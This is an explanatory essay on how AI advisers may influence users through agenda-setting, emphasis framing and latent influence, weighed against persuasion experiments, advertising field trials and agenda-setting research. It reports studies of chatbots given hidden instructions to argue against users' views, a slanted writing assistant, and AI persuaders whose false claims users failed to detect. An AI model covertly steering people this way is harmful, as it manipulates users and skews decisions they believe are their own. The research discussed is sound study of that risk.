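# Agenda-setting, framing and latent influence versus measured persuasion in AI advisers

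## What a persuasion experiment measures and what it leaves out

AI advisers are chatbots and writing assistants that people consult before deciding or writing something. Researchers in political science, communication and AI safety disagree about how much influence these systems, and the companies that build them, have over users. Much of the evidence comes from persuasion experiments, in which a chatbot argues for a position and researchers then ask people for their views. Sceptics point out that the effects become very small under realistic conditions, and conclude that developers have little influence over users. Their opponents make what can be called the wrong-channel argument. They say an adviser influences users mainly through which issues it brings up, how it describes them and which words it suggests, so small effects in these experiments do not show that its influence is small.

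Suppose a transport official must decide whether remote sensors should replace engineers' yearly bridge inspections, and asks an AI adviser. She gives no instruction about viewpoint, emphasis or sources, so she gets the adviser default, which is how the system answers without such instructions. The answer has four paragraphs on the money saved and one sentence on the cracks that sensors miss. Every statement is true. She chooses the sensors and orders a second AI system to write the tender and cancel the engineers' contracts, which it does exactly as she wants.

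Much AI safety research aims at that obedience. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) note in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that the problem of building systems that act on their operators' goals has received more attention than the shifts in opinion that widespread use of language models might cause. Obedience gives no protection if the official formed her wish with the first system's help, because the second system has only that wish to guide it.

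Officials already leave some of this selecting to AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of doing this on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them, though the choice shapes the evidence on which a government acts. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses one generative tool to summarise the case and another to search policy in every asylum decision. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. These examples show that the case of the official at the bridge desk is plausible, but not that a slanted selection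 has changed a decision.

The sceptics know about agenda-setting and framing, so the dispute is mostly about how large their effects are. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's part in the 2024 elections by the media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, mentions both and describes them as models of "smaller, indirect effects". In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots change minds when researchers pay people to talk to them, but doubts that people would engage in the same way on their own time. On the other side, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) applies the communication scholar Robert Entman's framing theory to language models. In that theory, a text can guide interpretation through what it makes prominent, the causes it names and the moral judgements it makes, as well as through the facts it asserts.

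### The kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing what someone thinks of a thing by telling them something about it. A neighbour mentions that the new bakery uses real butter, and her friend thinks better of the bakery. Measured persuasion is the change a message causes in a stated attitude or choice, as estimated by comparing randomly assigned groups.

Agenda-setting is influence on which issues people consider important, rather than on what they think about them. For example, a local paper leads with burglaries for a month, and readers begin to name crime as the town's main problem without forming new opinions about what to do. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes a strong correlation between media emphasis and the importance audiences give to an issue, while *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and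 Rinke, 2016) describes a causal effect in which more coverage leads people to see the issue as more salient. Salience is how prominent an issue or consideration is in a person's mind when they make a judgment.

Agenda-setting can lead to priming. Once crime is on their minds, the same readers judge the mayor by the police rather than the roads. Their standard for judging the mayor has changed, even if their opinion of the police has not.

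Framing means describing something so that some aspects, causes or values stand out over others. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds. Equivalency framing uses logically identical wordings, such as describing a yoghurt as 97% fat-free or as containing 3% fat. Shoppers prefer the first, but that preference rests on an arbitrary feature of the description. Emphasis framing uses wordings that are not logically identical and draw attention to different considerations. A candidate who talks about the economy throughout a campaign leads voters to compare the candidates on economic policy, while one who talks about foreign affairs leads them to compare the candidates on that instead, and perhaps to vote differently. A preference that changes in this way may rest on a good reason the voter had overlooked, and Druckman concludes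 that citizens mostly use frames competently.

Scheufele and Tewksbury would rather reserve the word "framing" for differences in presentation. They object that if discussing an issue's financial risks and discussing its social consequences count as two frames, then "framing" covers most of persuasion. Their warning applies here, because anyone can make framing look powerful by defining it broadly enough. Still, most of what an AI adviser does by default is framing in the broad sense, since it involves choosing which considerations get space. The dispute about AI advisers is therefore mainly about this kind, called emphasis framing.

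Latent influence works through selection, emphasis or suggested wording that the recipient does not recognise as an attempt to persuade. For example, a mail program might suggest "Sounds great!" as the reply to an invitation, and an undecided recipient might tap it and then go. Jakesch and colleagues use the related term latent persuasion for opinion change that occurs because a language model produces some views more often than others. No one has to intend it, since they note that a model may be "opinionated by accident". *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) adds a concern about memory, which is that users may adopt an argument the model introduced and treat it as a clarification of their own view.

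### How researchers put a number on persuasion

Persuasion experiments randomly assign people either to talk to a chatbot or to join a control group that doesn't. Only chance separates the groups at the outset, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation. The control group is needed because people's views may have changed anyway, for example in response to the news. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use chatbots differ from non-users in many other ways.

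Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups after they had used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. The control group kept using the unmodified chatbot. The second group got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The third group kept the unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The first and third groups were treated identically until that conversation, so comparing their attitudes before it checks the random assignment. The difference was negligible, at 0.009 standard deviations.

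The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average and serves as the common unit for results on different scales. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Jakesch and colleagues scored sentences that participants wrote about social media from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good for society). Participants with a slanted writing assistant differed from those without one by about 0.29 on average. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.29 ÷ 0.58 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average member of the treated group above about 69% of the control group. In the basic-income trial, d was 0.034 for eight weeks of hidden argument and 0.36 for the single open conversation, which on the same assumption correspond to about 51% and 64%.

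Researchers who look at enough outcomes and subgroups will find an apparent effect by chance. To guard against this, they can preregister their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they see the results, and label any later analyses as post hoc. Velez and colleagues preregistered the main comparison between hidden argument and control. Their estimate of what the result would mean in votes, about one percentage point in an imagined referendum, is post hoc. Preregistration doesn't help if researchers chose the wrong question to study.

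### Attitudes as a weighted sum

Political psychologists often write an attitude as a sum over considerations:

overall judgement = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the person's rating of how good or bad the policy is on one consideration, and each w is the weight she gives that consideration. In the example below, the weights add up to 1, so one can rise only if at least one other falls.

Suppose the official rates the bridge sensors +2 on cost and −1 on safety. With weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for safety, her judgement comes to (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = +0.8, and she buys the sensors. Three influences could lead her to refuse them instead.

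| | Cost: weight × rating | Safety: weight × rating | Engineers' jobs: weight × rating | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × −1 | does not come to mind | +0.8 |
| Persuasion | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.4 × −1 | does not come to mind | −0.1 |
| Agenda-setting and priming | 0.3 × 2 | 0.7 × −1 | does not come to mind | −0.1 |
| Emphasis framing | 0.4 × 2 | 0.3 × −1 | 0.3 × −2 | −0.1 |

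Persuasion changes ratings. To bring her judgement down to −0.1 this way, someone has to convince her that the savings deserve a 0.5 and not a 2, which is a large change. Agenda-setting and priming change weights. An adviser that dwells on collapsed bridges lowers the weight on cost to 0.3 and raises the other to 0.7, and the judgement drops to −0.1 with both ratings unchanged. (With a weight of w on cost, the total is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, so she refuses once cost counts for less than a third.) Framing changes which considerations enter and how much they count, and here it brings in the engineers' jobs. Scheufele and Tewksbury make a similar distinction in psychological terms. Agenda-setting and priming make a consideration easier to recall, while framing suggests that the consideration applies to the matter. They also suspect that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting and priming,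 and that framing needs an attentive reader.

If researchers survey the official after the weights have changed and ask her to rate the sensors on cost and on safety, she will still answer +2 and −1, and they will report no effect. They will detect the effect if they instead ask whether she supports the sensors.

Even the second question can fail when researchers average the answers of a group. Moving 0.3 of weight from cost to safety changes a person's total by 0.3 × (safety rating − cost rating), which for the official is −0.9. For a colleague who rates the sensors −1 on cost and +2 on safety, the total rises from +0.2 to +1.1. Their average total is 0.5 both before and after, so a comparison of group averages gives a d of zero even though the official has reversed her decision. Researchers can detect these changes by splitting people according to their earlier ratings, but only if they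 think to do so.

The model separates weights from ratings more cleanly than people do. A vivid paragraph about cracks probably raises the weight a reader gives to safety and lowers the safety rating at the same time, and an experimenter would have trouble telling how much of each happened. People can also argue openly about weights, as in "safety must come first," which any reader would recognize as an argument.

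### A claim about outcomes and a claim about delivery

The wrong-channel argument runs together two complaints that need separate answers.

The claim about outcomes is that persuasion studies measure how people rate single considerations when they should measure how much weight people give each one. How far this is true depends on the questionnaire. Velez and colleagues asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether participants would support one of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. These questions come much closer to measuring overall support, so a general shift of weights against the policy should have shown up in the answers. They would not show whether participants had come to see basic income as a more important issue or had started to judge politicians by it. For a trial like this, the claim therefore holds mainly for those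 two effects and for shifts in weight that cancel each other out.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that studies which measure only attitudes may overlook AI's capacity to mobilise people who already agree but have not yet acted. This is a real gap, but it concerns behaviour and is not evidence that AI changes how much weight people give to different considerations.

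The claim about delivery is that the studies test open messages, whereas the influence that matters comes through selection and suggestion that nobody notices. It is independent of the claim about outcomes. Jakesch and colleagues used an unannounced slant and then asked an ordinary attitude question, so their experiment answers the claim about delivery but not the one about outcomes. The hidden arm of the basic-income trial also bears on delivery, and sceptics can point to its effect, which was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. But the chatbot in that arm still made an argument, by remarking on basic income in a conversation about something else. It was not instructed to leave considerations out of its answers or to offer people sentences to use as their own. Velez and colleagues themselves allow that a chatbot drawing on biased sources might have larger effects.

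Their control group also used a chatbot, with its ordinary default, so the comparison isolates the effect of the hidden instruction. Any effect the default had on people's views was present in both groups and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. To estimate the influence of a default, researchers need a comparison group that has a different default or no adviser at all.

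## The case that influence is small

The sceptics' case depends on decades of research into campaigns and advertising, not on an experiment that compares one default with another. They hold that people remain about as hard to persuade when messages reach them in a new way. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, traces this view to the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s and says that today's social scientists may dismiss the question of chatbots' influence. Simon and Altay restate the view at length in *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025 after an election cycle in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They conclude that AI, which commentators had warned would wreck those elections, mattered much less than familiar factors such as politicians' willingness to lie.

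### Why people are hard to persuade

A voter who sees a campaign message usually already has a party, often since youth, along with a job, friends and a settled idea of whose side she is on. Simon and Altay think these usually outweigh any message and shape how people take in new information. The weighted sum from the previous section roughly illustrates why a message then has so little effect. Suppose party loyalty has a weight of 0.7 in a voter's judgement of a candidate, and his tax plan has a weight of 0.1. An advertisement that turns her rating of the plan from +2 to −2, an unusually large effect, lowers her overall judgement by 0.4, while her loyalty, at a rating of +2, still contributes 1.4.

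Persuasion tends to have small effects even when a lot of money is spent on it. Total spending in the 2024 US election cycle came to more than $15 billion, yet Simon and Altay cite many studies in which political advertising had little or no effect. Commercial advertising has small effects too. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 751 estimates for brand advertising found an average short-term elasticity of 0.12, which means that a firm that advertises 10% more can expect to sell about 1.2% more. Anti-smoking campaigns also reduce smoking much less than a rise in the price of cigarettes does.

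Simon and Altay draw their psychology from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are epistemically vigilant. People compare what others tell them with what they already believe, and they consider who is speaking and how good the argument is. Friends and colleagues are often wrong, but few people overhaul their politics as a result. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis as evidence that people are, if anything, too suspicious. Its more than 194,000 participants, from 40 countries, were good at spotting false news but doubted too much of the true news.

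Vigilant people can still be persuaded. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed it at once because sources they trusted all reported it. Most people change their minds completely when someone shows them the correct solution to a logic problem. So Mercier's account predicts that a chatbot will persuade people if they trust it or if it gives them good arguments. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information.

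A message also has to reach people to influence them. *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of Simon and Altay's argument, describes attention as "the main bottleneck", since voters in an election season already have more messages than they can read. People also choose much of what they see. Those who dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and a larger supply of such pages wouldn't change that demand.

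Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but Simon and Altay doubt that repetition works well outside the laboratory. In one study, repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats.

### Trials of real campaigns

In a field experiment on campaigning, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters during an actual election, and researchers later compare them with voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and also showed an average effect of zero.

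There were exceptions to the average of zero. According to a summary of the results in the magazine Mother Jones, advertising a few months before an election looked promising, but its effect had worn off by election day. The organisation Working America did better by running early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling and intuition. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day. So some people can be persuaded even in a presidential race, but a campaign has to work to find them.

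Another objection is that the doses in these trials are too small. One pollster compared them to a health study in which one group eats a single potato chip and the other eats none. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It withheld the advertisements from a random control group. The analysis covers 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group, all of whom Acronym thought persuadable.

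Overall turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.12, so the effect could not be distinguished from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump, a gap of 0.7 points that was just statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to split voters by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of them, so they used an estimate of each voter's support for Trump instead. They made the change after seeing early voting data but before seeing the final turnout.

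*Don't Panic Yet* says the trial exposed all 1.7 million people to an average of 754 advertisements, with minimal impact. That slightly overstates the exposure, because Facebook could match only about 60% of the treatment group to accounts, and the figure of 754 is the average for matched people. If the whole effect came through them, the gap in turnout among them was about 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or 1.2 points, which is still small. More seriously, Aggarwal and colleagues measured whether people voted but had no record of whom they voted for, so their trial can't show that the advertisements failed to change anyone's choice of candidate.

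From August, Acronym's campaign consisted almost entirely of promoted news, meaning real articles, with their publishers' branding, that Acronym chose and paid to place in people's feeds. Much of the treatment was therefore a slanted selection of journalism, which is closer than a conventional attack advertisement to what an AI adviser might do. The wrong-channel argument should take this into account, because the effect on turnout was still small. Nobody measured whether the campaign changed which issues people thought mattered.

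Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed advertisements rather than adding them. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta replaced all political advertisements with non-political ones for randomly chosen participants. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, though half the group saw about nine or fewer.

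Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinion of the candidates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations. But there wasn't much persuasion to remove, because each party mostly advertised to its own supporters, and only 26% of the presidential advertisements on Facebook aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations.

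Allcott and colleagues found "no detectable effect", but they calculate that $1,000 of additional advertising could have won up to 30 net votes without contradicting the data. An earlier estimate for television advertising was six votes per $1,000. The result is therefore consistent both with advertising that does nothing and with advertising five times as cost-effective as television. Sceptics can fairly say that the effect on public opinion as a whole was minimal, but not that buying the advertisements was pointless.

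### Chatbots do better than advertisements

Conversations with chatbots have changed opinions by much more than any of this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared language models with human persuaders. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a g of 0.02, where g is the effect size d corrected for small samples. The models therefore did about as well as people. This doesn't support the sceptics, because g doesn't measure how much either one changed opinions. It would have been zero if both had moved people by ten points.

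The average of 0.02 also describes older systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages, several of them written by GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The individual results behind the average varied a good deal.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversations with AI models changed people's political views. The team, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Across the conditions, their agreement ended up 9.4 points higher on average than in a control group that nobody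 tried to persuade. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Some of these results support the sceptics. Giving the models personal information about the people they talked to added only 0.43 points, which lends little support to the old fear of microtargeting, in which campaigns tailor messages to personal data. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, which is roughly what Mercier would predict, since he expects good arguments to move people.

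In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the institute's researchers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of chatbots with that of random online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm and elite debaters, including four world champions. The better performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

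| Persuader | Change in agreement against control (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it performed the same as the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. The 2025 meta-analysis found models and people equally persuasive,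 but these newer results supersede it.

These numbers are hard to compare directly with those from the advertising trials because the units differ. A rise of 9.4 points on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 9.4% of people switched sides, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues' 0.7 points are a share of voters. Standard deviations allow a better comparison. The single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' basic-income trial had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about 15 times the largest effect on Trump's favourability consistent with Allcott and colleagues' data. Part of that difference must come from the subject. Few Americans were still making up their minds about Trump in October 2020, and many had probably never thought hard about basic income. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can move voters' preferences too, but most of the large effects here concern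 policies.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checks of the conversations are some evidence against the idea of epistemic vigilance. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also could not tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Simon and Altay could reasonably reply that vigilance depends on reputation and second opinions, and that people in a single paid conversation with a stranger have access to neither. But they would then have to give up the stronger claim that people can generally recognise a bad argument from the argument alone.

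### From one conversation to a population

Simon's main objection to these experiments is that researchers paid the participants. Both of the institute's papers accept the point. In the 2026 experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues call such conditions "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context". The objection has limits, because people in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet stayed for an average of seven. However, they had agreed to take part in a study, unlike someone who wants to know the football results.

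Getting people to see AI persuasion also costs money. *Don't Panic Yet* quotes a study by Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders "under ideal conditions of forced exposure" but that campaigns can still expand their traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion. Simon adds that people who dislike what a chatbot tells them will find reasons to discount it, as they already do with politicians and newspapers.

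The human results in the table give some idea of how much an effect can shrink outside the laboratory. Professional canvassers changed opinions by 6.9 points in paid conversations. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on votes. The comparison is loose because the first figure measures policy opinions minutes after a conversation and the second measures candidate choice in a general election. Still, the AI's larger effect would probably also shrink outside the laboratory.

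The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

A rough calculation combines fading with reach. Suppose 7% of voters each had one conversation in which a chatbot argued for the same side. Average agreement across all voters would rise by about 0.9 points (0.07 × 12.9) at first, and the rise would shrink to about 0.13 points (0.07 × 1.9) some months later. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the rise would be about 6.5 points at first and about 1 point later. The calculation leaves out repeated conversations, whose effects might add up. It also assumes that every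 chatbot pushes the same way, which would require unusual coordination or a very dominant product.

The sceptics Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in six countries, in which 5% of people had used generative AI to get the latest news, and a larger 2025 survey that put the share at 7%. These numbers are now old, and Simon and Altay expected them to rise. By September 2026, according to Badouard, millions of people in France were consulting a chatbot every day, mainly to look for information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of them discuss politics with the chatbots.

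For a claim about AI advisers, as opposed to one about election coverage, the number of people who use AI for information of any kind is a better starting point than the number who use it for news. The official who asks about bridge sensors isn't getting the news, and neither is someone who asks whether to join a union or how a new pension rule works. In the 2024 survey, 24% of people had used generative AI to get information of some kind, nearly five times as many as had used it for the latest news.

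### What the sceptics say about the other channels

The sceptics have some reasons for calling agenda-setting and framing "smaller, indirect effects". Simon and Altay accept that politicians and other elites influence which issues get attention and how people describe them, but point out that the influence runs in both directions. A minister who talks about immigration every day may be raising public concern or responding to it, so a simple correlation between what elites emphasise and what people care about will overstate the elites' power.

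They make a similar point about party cues, the signals by which voters learn where their party stands. Voters follow these cues until the party's position goes too far against their own interests, and they still respond to arguments when they have a cue. Often a cue just leads people to the view they would have held if they had known more. If an AI adviser's emphasis works the same way, it will most influence people who know little about a matter and have little at stake in it.

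In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay also consider the worry that chatbots will give voters only one party's views, leave out minority views or crowd out better sources. They say none of this has "so far been empirically validated". They find it "particularly problematic" that a chatbot often gives a single answer where a search engine gives a list. But they expect the damage to be limited, because people come across other information all the time and because developers can add links to sources or make chatbots decline certain questions.

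The remark is too strong as a general statement about slanted AI, though it may well have been a fair description of research on elections in mid-2025. Two years earlier, Jakesch and colleagues had already measured an effect from their slanted writing assistant. A lack of evidence is also a weak reason to rule out an effect when few people have looked for one. Simon and Altay don't claim otherwise, and they allow that such effects "could be problematic" for democratic life even if they decide no elections. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode the public's trust in them.

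Badouard reads the same evidence with a different emphasis. He accepts the long record of research against direct media influence, but he takes the laboratory studies to show that chatbots influence people mainly through how they select and present information. The institute's finding that facts persuade better than rhetorical technique fits this reading, because if people are moved by the information they receive, the choice of that information matters a good deal.

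### The step from campaigns to defaults

*Don't Panic Yet* is about elections and doesn't claim to explain what happens when someone asks an AI adviser an ordinary question. People who use it to argue that developers have little influence reason roughly that campaigns spend fortunes on persuasion and barely succeed, so an adviser's default, which isn't even meant to persuade, must have less effect still.

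The best direct support for this is the tiny effect of hidden argument in the basic-income trial. People had some reason to use that chatbot, so several of the objections to survey experiments don't apply. But none of the trials in this section, including that one, compared defaults. Applying their results on campaigns to defaults is an inference, and its weak point is the assumption that a default works like a weaker campaign.

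The sceptics' argument relies heavily on how hard and expensive it is for campaigns to get people's attention. Acronym paid about $4.46 per voter to put items in front of people who had not asked for them, and about 1% of the promoted news advertisements on Facebook got a click. The transport official, by contrast, asks the adviser a question herself and reads the answer because she needs it, so its developer doesn't have to pay to reach her. Hackenburg and colleagues see a related source of power for the companies that supply AI, which could tilt a contest between two sides by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

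Vigilance against false claims only partly protects people from selective emphasis. If the adviser tells the official that sensors never miss a crack, she may well doubt it, and her engineers certainly will. But if it covers the cracks in one true sentence and the savings in four paragraphs, she has no false claim to catch. To notice what is missing, she needs to know the subject or ask someone who does. The official can ask her engineers, but someone consulting a chatbot at home about a pension may have no obvious person to ask.

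Whether persuasion fades matters less for an official's decision than for an election. A campaign that persuades a voter in May needs her to stay persuaded until November, but the official can order the sensors the afternoon she reads the answer. If her enthusiasm fades by spring, the engineers' contracts will already have ended. For such decisions the 12.9 points are more relevant than the 1.9, though whether an unprompted slant has an effect anywhere near 12.9 points is a separate question.

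The sceptics' case is strongest on questions where the parties have taken sides, because party loyalty makes opinions hard to change. An AI adviser that quietly added a few considerations about a presidential candidate would face the same settled opinions as any other persuader. But most questions people ask an adviser have no party line and no rival campaign to present the other side. Allcott and colleagues warn that their result comes from the last weeks of a hard-fought presidential race, and that advertising may have more effect where opinions are less settled.

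Simon and Altay similarly allow that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in data voids, which are subjects on which few messages circulate. However, they see no clear reason why it would do better there than content written by people. Bridge inspection is much closer to a data void than a presidential election is.

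## The case from agenda-setting research

The sceptics' case draws on the work of scholars who set out to study persuasion. In May 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet began interviewing voters in Erie County, Ohio. They returned to the same panel of 600 people about once a month until the presidential election in November, so they could see who had changed sides. By October, 53% of the panel still held their original voting intention, and only 8% had switched parties. The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds before it began.

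Joseph Klapper summed up two decades of such research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media usually reinforce the views people already hold, partly because people choose messages they agree with and discuss them with like-minded friends. Researchers call this finding minimal effects. However, Klapper thought the media were good at creating opinions on new issues, where people had no earlier view to defend, and this exception matters for AI advisers.

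Repeated findings of small effects discouraged researchers, and many moved to a different question. In 1922, Walter Lippmann had compared the press to a searchlight that picks one episode after another out of the dark. In 1963, the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Cohen offered this as an observation, without measuring it. His claim is also an early form of the wrong-channel argument.

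The Erie County team found few converts in 1940, so if the campaign changed which issues people there cared about, it changed few votes by doing so. The team would have counted a voter as a convert even if she switched sides because she began to judge the candidates by a different issue. They also followed individuals, so moves in opposite directions could not have cancelled out. Agenda-setting might still have mattered in another way, because a government that hears more complaints about one problem may act on it, whoever wins.

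### Two lists in Chapel Hill

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested Cohen's remark during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, because they expected such voters to be the most open to campaign news. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and grouped the answers by issue. They then ranked the issues by how many voters named them and treated that ranking as the public's agenda.

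Over about the same weeks, they coded the news in nine outlets that these voters used, including local newspapers, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and two television networks. They assigned each story to a subject and classed it as major or minor by its length and position. They then ranked the issues by amount of coverage to get the media's agenda. The main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights.

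A rank correlation measures how closely two such lists agree. For each issue, take the difference d between its place on one list and its place on the other. For n issues with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed ones. If two lists of five issues differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the d² add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five issues, only five agree with a given list that well or better, so chance would produce such a match about 4% of the time. McCombs and Shaw reported correlations of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, which means that the voters' ranking of the issues by importance almost exactly matched the media's ranking by coverage.

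McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters had taken in only the news that suited them. Some of the undecided voters leaned towards a party, and if they had been listening selectively, their priorities should have most closely matched the news about that party. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their party.

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the news put these issues into voters' minds. Editors who wanted to sell papers may have covered what their readers already worried about. Or editors and voters may both have been responding to the same events, such as the Vietnam War, which voters in 1968 did not need newspapers to recognize as important. McCombs and Shaw also compared the priorities of a whole group of voters with those of a whole set of outlets, so they did not show that a voter who watched one network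 adopted that network's priorities.

Later researchers compared the two lists over time, which helps somewhat. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) review this work in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. One study found that public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation rose and fell with national media attention over two decades. But the most sophisticated study of a single moment found only modest effects, which depended on context in ways nobody could explain. Iyengar and colleagues judged that the description "stunningly successful" overstated the evidence considerably.

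Hundreds of studies have since repeated some version of the Chapel Hill design. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem pooled 90 of them and found an average correlation of 0.53. Yunjuan Luo and colleagues (2019) pooled 67 studies from 1972 to 2015 and found 0.49. So the typical match between the media's list and the public's is real but much looser than in Chapel Hill. An average correlation can't show whether the media's list influences the public's or the other way around.

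### Edited newscasts

Iyengar and colleagues tested whether news coverage of a problem causes concern about it by altering the newscasts that people watched. They advertised in New Haven, Connecticut, for participants in a study of television, and paid each of them $20. On the first day, the participants filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how important they thought eight national problems were. Over the next four days, they came to a converted office and watched what they believed was a recording of the previous evening's national news. On the sixth day, they answered the questions about the eight problems again.

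The recordings were mostly genuine. Iyengar and colleagues replaced some stories in the middle of each broadcast with earlier network stories about a chosen problem. They asked participants not to watch the national news at home that week, since anyone who did might have noticed the changes. They told participants that the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes, and nobody expressed suspicion in discussions afterwards.

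Over the four days of the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of added stories on weaknesses in American defence, while 15 people saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of the eight problems before the experiment and second, behind inflation, by the end. The control group's ranking of defence did not change.

The second experiment, in February 1981, had three groups of 14 or 15 people. Each group saw added stories on one problem (defence, pollution or inflation) and nothing on the other two. The importance scale ran from 4 to 20. Iyengar and colleagues predicted each person's final score from their first-day score, then measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction.

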